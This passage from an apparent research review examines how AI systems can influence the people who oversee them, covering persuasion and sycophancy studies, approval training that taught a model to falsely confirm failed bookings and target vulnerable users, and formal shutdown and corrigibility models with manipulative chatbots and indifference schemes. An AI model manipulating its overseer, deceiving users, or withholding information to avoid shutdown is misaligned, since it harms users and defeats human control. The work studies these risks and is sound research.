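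This protection works only if she keeps objecting. If the agent goes by her preferences at payoff and can also make her glad that it changed her mind, m disappears and influence is worth 1 − k again. Likewise, influenced Bob would be happy to be a conspiracy theorist and would want to remain one. Deferring to the person's original views about change would prevent this, but it would create a new form of lock-in. Someone taught by a cult never to doubt its teachings would then have no legitimate way to start doubting them.

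Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to a person's sense of who she is and her most general values. The deeper layers usually change more slowly, so an agent might reasonably give them more weight when they conflict with a passing urge. But they still change over a lifetime, and an agent that stays with someone for years could affect them.

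Alice clearly told her assistant to ignore her future requests for unhealthy food. Nobody had manipulated her, and she foresaw exactly how her preferences would change. But the assistant can't hold her to her decision while leaving her in full control. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI system, unlike a person, could reliably carry out such a plan, "assuming the person cannot switch it off". If Alice keeps the off switch, she can cancel the arrangement whenever she is hungry, but if she gives it up, she can no longer stop the assistant when it has misunderstood her.

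## Evidence that trained systems influence the people who judge them

The formal models predict that an agent scored by a person's verdict will change the person whenever that is easier than earning the verdict. There is strong evidence that real AI systems can change people's minds. There is good evidence that training on people's approval can reward systems for doing so, although the most detailed evidence comes from simulated users. There is little evidence that systems plan to do it.

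Someone may give an answer a thumbs-up because their preferences or beliefs have changed, or just because they enjoyed being agreed with. Most studies measure stated attitudes, beliefs or approval, and hardly any test whether a person's underlying preferences have changed.

### How far a conversation changes people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about British policy questions, and people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Randomly recruited persuaders moved these ratings 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points more. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among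 people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These results therefore don't show that the AI manipulated anyone. Someone who changes her mind after hearing more facts may be better informed, but an agreement scale doesn't measure whether she is.

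In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Persuasion by AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg's team found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a system instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. Their 3,160 participants first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their existing view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up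 naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a ballot proposal, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one was not statistically significant.

The hidden persuasion failed largely because the chatbot had too few chances to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would be only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored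 it. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later.

For most political topics, the eight-week result is probably the better guide to everyday risk. An overseer is more exposed to persuasion, because if she asks an agent to explain a proposal before she approves it, she herself raises the subject on which the agent might try to persuade her.

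However, an off switch responds to what the overseer does, and people's attitudes are a poor guide to their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that changes in attitude and changes in behavior were uncorrelated. In one of its studies, giving people information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to act. An agent might therefore convince an overseer that its plan is good and still be switched off, or keep her from pressing the switch without changing her mind about the plan.

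### People often prefer agreement

A system can win approval by agreeing with people instead of changing their minds. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

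In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward it for making people less willing to make amends.

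A more recent experiment found the same preference but no comparable effect on opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to be objective, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. In a separate test, simulated users pressed these versions to accept wrong answers. The objective version finished with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the baseline 60 percent and the most sycophantic 9 percent. The human participants nevertheless rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction.

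Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. With about 50 people per version and fewer than four exchanges on average, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Sycophancy may also strengthen opinions more than it changes them. People moved away from neutral in 28 percent of discussions with the baseline and 19 percent with the objective version, although Naveed and Fain report these figures only descriptively. In a companion experiment, the four versions made no detectable difference to the quality of emails that people revised with their help. The ratings may partly reflect tone, since the sycophantic versions were warmer as well as more agreeable.

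*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious and more if they found it enthusiastic, while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. Training on approval might therefore remove flattery that people notice and leave the rest. Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how it affected them.

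### Training on approval

These experiments show what people reward, but not what a system learns when developers train it on those rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings:

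- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, approved of encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users with strong political opinions approved of agreement, and the model learned to agree with even extreme ones.
- Users asked for a booking that failed because of an error they couldn't see. The model learned to tell them it had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
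- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave higher ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to try it.

The first two settings show a system adapting to what users already wanted. The user's beliefs change in the booking setting, and their choices change in the last one. None of the settings shows that the user's basic values changed, and the simulated users had no values beyond their instructions.

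Real users are unlikely to all be so easy to exploit, so the researchers also trained the model with a mixed population in the drug-taking setting and others like it. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background and encourage only them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity stayed about the same as before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model then more often discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

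*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with real evaluators. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. The researchers asked 35 people to check answers about long stories within three minutes, and 10 students to check computer programs within ten. For the stories, the researchers tried a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbots, and a specific one, based on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests. The table shows how RLHF changed the results.

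| Task and reward | Share of outputs people approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs became hardly any more correct, but people approved more of them because the wrong ones had become more convincing. Some contained invented quotations, for example, and some were programs that passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try. This is a change in belief, and it reduces the overseer's competence in the off-switch sense because her verdict matches her own preferences less often.

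The result no longer looks like good evidence about ordinary RLHF. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories. When they gave the full stories to both the language model and the reward model, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the language model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate.

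Their correction has limits too. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the specific reward model or the programming experiment, even though about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. When they went back to the truncated stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. The episode suggests that approval is most likely to reward deception when a model can't find the right answer and can gain approval only by sounding right, just as the booking assistant could please its users only by hiding the error. If honest work can earn approval, training may reward that instead.

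### Approval in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

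This is the clearest case in which user approval appears to have made a widely used system worse. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much the ratings contributed, and its account doesn't measure any effect on users' beliefs. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says that more users would be able to test models and give feedback before release. That could catch many faults, but OpenAI had released this version partly because users approved of it.

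*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of these, at 0.076 percent, or about one conversation in 1,300. Usually Claude validated something the user already suspected, such as a plot against her, and she built on its answer. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

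In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 percent, they had taken an action that didn't fit their own values, such as sending a message the AI had written and then saying "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people may never return to report what happened. But the study can't show that the AI caused the beliefs, since many users already had suspicions and sought confirmation. Another limitation is that the conversations were classified by another version of Claude, although its ratings were usually close to human ones.

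Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms. Their ratings were still above average when they had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, partly because many of them had expressed regret. People therefore seem to rate harmful influence poorly when they notice it. If the influence has changed what they believe, they may approve of it, much as the converted Bob decides under final reward whether his conversion was good.

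In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The topics people discussed don't fully explain the rise. More vulnerable people may also have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

A reward model's scores can differ from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated up to 32 responses to each, and picked the one that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training on approval can reward harmful influence, but how strongly it does so depends on what else developers reward.

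### Little evidence of planning

A system can learn to influence people without planning to. In the Llama experiments, the model produced varied responses and training reinforced those that users liked. If some responses happened to mislead users and got good ratings, similar ones became more common, even if the model didn't predict how a user would change. The model targeted 2 percent of users, which shows that it learned to respond differently to different people, but it could have done this by associating users' backgrounds with their ratings.

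Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it also expressed willingness to manipulate or deceive her for her own benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim outright. This reasoning resembles planning but may not be evidence of it, because the model was trained without written reasoning, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers think training had taught the model to find justifications for whatever had earned reward.

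Better evidence would come from a system that accepts lower ratings now to change someone and receive higher ratings later. The advice setting comes closest, because the higher ratings arrived only after the user had acted, but trial and error over two turns could teach a model that pattern too. When the researchers extended training to as many as ten turns, harmful behavior didn't clearly increase. Training was unstable at that length, so this is a weak test of the prediction that influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

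In the persuasion experiments with newer models, the researchers told the systems what to argue for. The experiments therefore show that a system that aims to persuade its overseer could often do so, but not that any system has adopted that aim without being told to.

### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Designers can also influence people on purpose, to make their feedback easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery game in which a vehicle moves around a grid and scores points. They taught people how scoring worked, showed them pairs of short paths and asked which was better. An algorithm then tried to infer the scoring rules from the answers.

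To do this, it needs a preference model, an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. The paper's models all take the form

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

but differ in what G measures:

- Under partial return, G is the sum of the rewards along the path.
- Under regret, G is minus the value lost through poor decisions. Each step loses V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\* is the best total achievable from state s and Q\* is the best achievable after taking action a there.
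- Under change in expected return, G is the reward along the path plus the best total achievable from its end, minus the best achievable from its start. If actions have no random effects, this gives the same answers as regret.

Suppose the goal is worth 50 and is ten moves away, each move subtracts 1 and each coin adds 1. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, while path B goes three moves toward the goal and collects none. Path A scores 0 and path B scores −3, so partial return predicts that people will choose A with 95 percent probability. But the best possible total score is 40 starting with B and 37 starting with A, so regret predicts that they will choose B with the same probability. If a person chooses B for that reason, an algorithm that assumes partial return will attribute the choice to some hidden reward along B.

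Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared several ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model, each against a control group.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Did answers move toward the target? | Did the algorithm learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show G for each path | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show G for each path | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
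| Teach people to calculate G | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach people to calculate G | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change only the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change only the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
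| Change the question, with random effects in the game | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Change the question, with random effects in the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing people G requires the designers to know the true rewards, so it is only a proof of concept, but the other methods are practical. To change the question, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In the game with random effects, the question meant to move answers toward change in expected return instead moved them significantly toward regret. Teaching regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people, although their answers were already close to regret without any teaching.

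Most of the groups were very small. The significance tests also compared individual answers, and each person gave dozens, so the tests may overstate how reliably the methods would work on new people.

The researchers tried to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they tried to make the planner known so that an algorithm could infer the reward. This can improve alignment if people can express everything they care about in the required form. A person who answers "better decision-making" when the algorithm is designed for exactly that answer provides more usable information without giving up any of her own judgement.

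People's answers can fit a preference model more closely without improving alignment. People who learned to calculate partial return gave answers that fit the model well, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in what partial return can identify. They could discover the problem only because they had set the true rewards themselves. When an algorithm learns a person's own values, there are no known true rewards to check against, so a better fit might look like success.

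Training people to fit the model can also remove the evidence that it is wrong. Suppose an overseer dislikes a delivery route because it passes a school, but the algorithm's reward function includes only time and fuel. Before training, her answers would look inconsistent, which might lead designers to notice the missing feature. If they teach her to compare routes by time and fuel, her answers will become consistent and no longer reflect her concern about the school. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting missing features would then be less likely to find a problem, because it relies on her orders failing to fit the model.

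The experiment also could not test whether such training leaves people's values unchanged, because the participants were using values they had just been given. If people partly form their preferences while answering questions, teaching them to answer differently might change what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different preference models. For example, answers based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Comparing such sets might also reveal when a person's answers depend more on her training than on her values.

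## Defining human control when the human can be influenced

An agent can obey every shutdown request and still escape control if it decides which requests its overseer makes. Carey and Everitt therefore proposed a definition of control that requires the agent both to shut down when the overseer asks and to leave her in a state where she asks when she should.

### Two decisions with a request between them

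Their model, which they call the shutdown problem, is a causal influence diagram containing this path:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is the agent's first decision, which can affect the human.
- H is her request. H = 0 asks the agent to shut down, and H = 1 lets it continue.
- D₂ is the agent's response to the request.
- S is 0 if the agent, along with any other agents it has created, really does shut down.
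- U is her utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

The off-switch game gave the agent three moves and usually assumed a rational or noisily rational human. In this framework, the agent can make any decision, and the human can respond in any way. Separating D₂ from S also makes it possible to model an agent that tries to obey but can't, because agents it created earlier are still running.

Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. She is equally likely to enjoy the conversation (l = 1) or not (l = 0). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate her (m = 1) or not (m = 0). Without manipulation, she asks it to continue (h = 1) if she is enjoying the conversation and to stop (h = 0) if she isn't. Manipulation reverses her request, so h = m ⊕ l, which is 1 when m and l differ. The chatbot then follows the request or does the opposite,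 either continuing (s = 1) or stopping (s = 0). Her utility is u = s(2l − 1), so continuing is worth +1 if she enjoys the conversation and −1 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

- It is obedient: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is set to "shut down" whatever she would otherwise have said, so the agent must also be ready to obey requests that she never in fact makes.
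- It ensures vigilance: whenever E[U | what she knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what she knows], she requests shutdown. U_{S=0} is the utility she would have if the agent shut down. She may also request shutdown when she doesn't need to.
- It is cautious: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves her no worse off than the neutral level.

All four of the chatbot's simple policies are cautious, since stopping is always worth 0, but they differ in the other two properties. Carey and Everitt discuss the first and last policies in the table, and the results for the others follow from the same equations.

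| What the chatbot does | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, follows the request | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulates, follows the request | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Doesn't manipulate, does the opposite | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | No | Yes | 0.5 |

The second policy shows why obedience isn't enough. The chatbot does exactly what the user asks, but it has misled her into asking for the wrong thing. Under the third policy, she asks for the right thing and the chatbot ignores her. The manipulated user in the last row still counts as vigilant because vigilance depends on what the agent will actually do. This chatbot stops whenever she isn't enjoying herself, so there is no harm for her request to prevent.

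Caution excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent running a town's power network removes the manual controls and then runs the network badly. Letting it continue is worth −5 to the overseer, and shutting it down would be worth −10. The agent is obedient because it would shut down if she requested it, and she is vigilant because she is right not to request it, but she still ends up with −5.

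Together, the three properties guarantee that her expected utility is at least zero. The proof divides the situations she could face according to what she knows:

1. In some situations, continuing is worse than shutdown. Because she is vigilant, she requests shutdown, and because the agent is obedient, it shuts down. She gets exactly the shutdown utility.
2. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown on average, given what she knows.
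3. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

The guarantee is modest, since an agent that always shut down harmlessly would also meet it. But corrigibility doesn't guarantee even this much if the overseer isn't vigilant. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved for a version of the partially observable off-switch game that a corrigible agent can leave the human worse off on average, and that an incorrigible one can leave her better off. Nayebi designed an agent that always waits for the human's verdict, but the proof that it benefits her assumes she is vigilant.

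Simpler definitions leave the overseer out. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) requires only that an agent eventually reaches a state of shutdown. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist shutdown for a while, even by inappropriately influencing the decision to shut it down. Including the overseer makes control a property of a particular agent and overseer together, so the same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

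### Serving her values without obeying her

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. An agent could instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if the agent shuts down whenever continuing is worse given what the overseer knows, whether or not she asks. If the agent is also cautious, her expected utility is again at least zero. The proof is the same, except that the agent shuts down in the first group of situations without her request.

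Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true. One chatbot manipulates its user into reversing her request, then does the opposite of what she asks. It is shutdown aligned but not shutdown instructable. Because the two reversals cancel out, it continues exactly when she enjoys the conversation. By her original values, it serves her as well as the honest chatbot does, with an average of 0.5.

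Now suppose she only wants the chatbot to obey her. She values a followed request at +1 and an ignored one at −1. The honest chatbot yields +1. The manipulative chatbot ignores every request, so it yields −1. Shutting it down would have yielded 0 on average, because half of her manipulated requests are for shutdown.

The manipulative policy also depends on the chatbot knowing exactly how its manipulation works. If the manipulation has no effect on her, doing the opposite of what she asks yields −0.5, while the honest policy still yields 0.5. Carey and Everitt give a similar example with three options, in which an agent that misjudges how manipulation distorts a person's reports does worse than if it had shut down.

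An agent that is unsure what the overseer wants has less room for this. Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown aligned agent must ensure vigilance and obey every request she actually makes, provided that:

- it doesn't always shut down;
- its second decision determines whether shutdown happens;
- it is cautious;
- whenever she requests shutdown or fails to be vigilant, it can't rule out that shutdown is better.

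Such an agent can't tell on its own when it should stop, so it has to let her make an accurate request and then follow it. The manipulative chatbot doesn't need an accurate request, because it can infer her values exactly from the one it has distorted. Alignment therefore gives an agent less reason to obey its overseer as it learns more about her.

### If she changed her mind

Alex Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible agents because such agents would still serve them if they changed their minds. He called this property non-obstruction. A test for it in the shutdown problem changes the overseer's utility function and the way she makes requests, but keeps the agent's policy the same. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, the overseer does at least as well on average as she would if the agent shut down.

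Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this, and Carey and Everitt proved a version of the conjecture. They showed that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. If a policy has both properties, they survive the change, so the earlier proof shows that the overseer does at least as well as under shutdown. For the converse, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the properties and construct a utility function that heavily penalizes the failure. For example, if the agent would ignore even one possible request, there is a possible overseer for whom that would be a disaster.

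The theorem doesn't involve caution, so the agent that removed the power network's manual controls counts as non-obstructive. Its overseer gets −5, which is better than the −10 she would get from shutting it down.

The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance matters more here. A user who has always enjoyed the chatbot never needs to ask it to stop, so she counts as vigilant even if she pays no attention. Suppose she comes to dislike the conversations but keeps talking out of habit. An obedient chatbot will continue, leaving her with −1 when shutdown would have given her 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because she is no longer vigilant after the change. But many of the changes an influential agent might cause would also end her vigilance, such as making her trust it too much or stop checking its work.

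The theorem also compares possible overseers who differ from the start. It shows that an obedient agent would have served a different overseer acceptably, as long as that overseer was vigilant, but it doesn't establish whether the agent may turn one overseer into the other.

### When the agent causes the change

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent could still manipulate the overseer's mood, her preferences or her instructions about matters other than shutdown. It would have to do enough good to compensate, or a vigilant overseer would switch it off. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 10 to her and the manipulation −3, letting the agent continue is worth 7, so she has no need to request shutdown. She would prefer the cure without the manipulation, but the definition compares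 the agent's policy only with shutdown.

They also write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This seems too strong. Suppose shutdown is worth 0, a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, and only the agent can tell which. If the agent tells the overseer, she stops the bad plans, and the average outcome is worth 0.8. If it says nothing, continuing is worth 0.6 given what she knows, so she counts as vigilant without ever requesting shutdown. The agent would obey her if she asked, and obeying would do no harm, so the policy is shutdown instructable. But by keeping quiet, the agent has avoided every shutdown she would have ordered had she known. Telling her every time that the plan is good, even when it isn't, would also satisfy the definition.

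The definition can miss a loss of skill in the same way. If the overseer stops noticing a warning sign, that sign is no longer part of what she knows, so she may still count as vigilant.

Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's utility, U, which is ambiguous if the agent's first decision changes her values. In the off-switch example, the agent can make her value the action at +1. If U means her values after the change, she never needs to request shutdown, so the agent is shutdown instructable even though it manipulated her.

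By her original preferences, the action is worth −1 in a fifth of cases. If she remembers that she used to dislike it, she can tell that shutdown would be better by those preferences, yet she doesn't request it. She is therefore not vigilant, and the definition correctly rules out the manipulation. But if she has forgotten, continuing is worth 0.6 given what she knows, and the agent again satisfies the definition. These calculations apply Carey and Everitt's definition to a case they don't discuss.

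Obedience doesn't refer to the human's utility, so it still protects her if she turns against the agent for reasons of her own. An agent that maximized her original preferences would override her, but an obedient one shuts down when told to, regardless of which preferences U represents. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives this as a reason to want a shutdown button. Even if people build agents that serve their present wishes, those wishes might change, and the agents might then be hard to redirect. With a shutdown button, people could shut them down and build new ones instead.

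If an agent has changed what the overseer believes or wants, that effect can continue after the agent is shut down. Shutdown would then fall short of Carey and Everitt's ideal, in which it ends the agent's influence on the world and returns control to the user. Caution requires the overall result of shutdown to be acceptable as measured by U, so it has the same ambiguity.

Even with a fixed overseer, it is hard to use U in practice. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who knew the overseer's true utility function could build an agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for her instructions. They see the definition mainly as a target for methods that don't require full knowledge of her values. Carey (2024) writes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive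 to provide the information she needs. Causal diagrams alone can't supply this theory. They can show that the agent's decision may affect her request, but they don't show exactly how she responds, and whether she stays vigilant depends on that.

### Whether an agent may cause its own shutdown

An agent that has to ensure vigilance will sometimes need to prompt a shutdown request. Suppose again that a plan is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. The overseer can now judge plans herself. She allows every good plan but notices only 70 percent of the bad ones. If the agent says nothing, the average value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74. If it warns her about every bad plan, she stops them all, and the average value is 0.8. The warnings raise the probability of a shutdown request from 14 to 20 percent.

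Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids agents from trying to raise that probability. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Humans have total control over an agent that leaves the button alone, and Thornley treats either kind of interference as a challenge to that control. The model doesn't specify whether an honest warning counts as interference. It would count as causing a press if leaving the button alone means saying nothing. But if leaving the button alone means keeping people properly informed, withholding the warning would count as preventing a press.

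The ban is meant to stop agents that want to be switched off and might mislead or frighten people into pressing the button. *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls this a "perverse variant" of shutdown resistance. Thornley argues that useful agents will often have preferences about the button. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in a run, and prefers discovering more facts to fewer both in short runs, which end in early shutdown, and in long ones. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on what else is available, it will prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of these pairs. Each such preference could give it a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

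A patient agent will also make sacrifices to control whether it is shut down. If it would forgo discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, it would forgo the same 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An agent that would rather be off than face some of its possible futures will make similar sacrifices to cause a shutdown.

Thorstad drops the ban because of cases where the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. One reply is that the agent could just stop if it saw the catastrophe coming, but it may be unable to stop other agents it has created, or it may be unsure of its own judgement and want a human to decide. The ban is also harder to justify once people have asked for a shutdown, because an agent that helps to get the button pressed is then cooperating with their decision.

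Without the ban, however, Thorstad's version of the problem doesn't directly forbid an agent from raising false alarms. Thorstad treats deception and manipulation as separate issues. Carey and Everitt's definition would even allow an agent to manipulate the overseer into being vigilant if the agent did enough good elsewhere. Nayebi keeps the ban and also requires every message from the agent to be true, which removes the agent's incentive to talk people into pressing the button for false reasons. This seems a better limit, because a true warning about a bad plan helps the overseer decide for herself.

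Truthfulness may not be enough if the human's preferences have changed. Suppose she once objected to a plan but has come to accept it after long reflection, and she remembers her old objections. If U represents her original preferences, she isn't vigilant when she lets the plan continue, so an agent that has to ensure vigilance must get her to request shutdown. It could do this using only true statements, by repeatedly reminding her of the facts that used to worry her and leaving out the ones that changed her mind. She would still decide whether to use the switch.

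## Designs that limit an agent's influence on its overseer

Designers need an objective for the agent as well as a definition of control. Researchers have proposed several objectives under which an agent gains nothing by influencing its overseer, or must keep its influence within limits. Most were designed for a fixed overseer, and some work better than others when the overseer's preferences, skill or knowledge can change.

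### Making the agent indifferent to her request

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent when the overseer requests shutdown. Let Rᴺ be its reward for the ordinary task and Rˢ its reward for shutting down properly, with H = 1 if she lets it continue and H = 0 if she requests shutdown. When she requests shutdown, the agent receives Rˢ plus

f = E[Rᴺ | H = 1] − E[Rˢ | H = 0]

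The Rˢ terms cancel when averaged over both cases, so the agent's first decision is worth E[Rᴺ | H = 1], however likely a request is. In the earlier example, continuing was worth 10, shutdown was worth 0, and disabling the button lost 1. The compensation is therefore 10, and the agent expects 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it.

An agent with this objective plans as if the request will never come. It has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working or to make sure that agents it builds will stop too. It can even raise its expected reward by controlling when she asks. Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy and worth 10 or hard and worth 0. If her requests don't depend on the difficulty, E[Rᴺ | H = 1] is 5. If the agent sets up a false alarm that frightens her into requesting shutdown whenever the task is hard, the expectation rises to 10.

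Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes both faults by maximizing

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

Here "do" sets her request from outside, so the agent can't affect how likely a request is or when it comes. The false alarm no longer helps the agent, because the first term is 5 with or without it. The second term gives the agent a reason to stay able to shut down.

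Carey and Everitt worked out when these methods make an agent shutdown instructable, with Rˢ set to a large penalty for failing to shut down. Utility indifference needs four conditions:

- every plan that is best on the assumption of no shutdown leaves the overseer vigilant;
- every such plan also leaves the agent able to obey;
- she might make either request, whatever the agent does;
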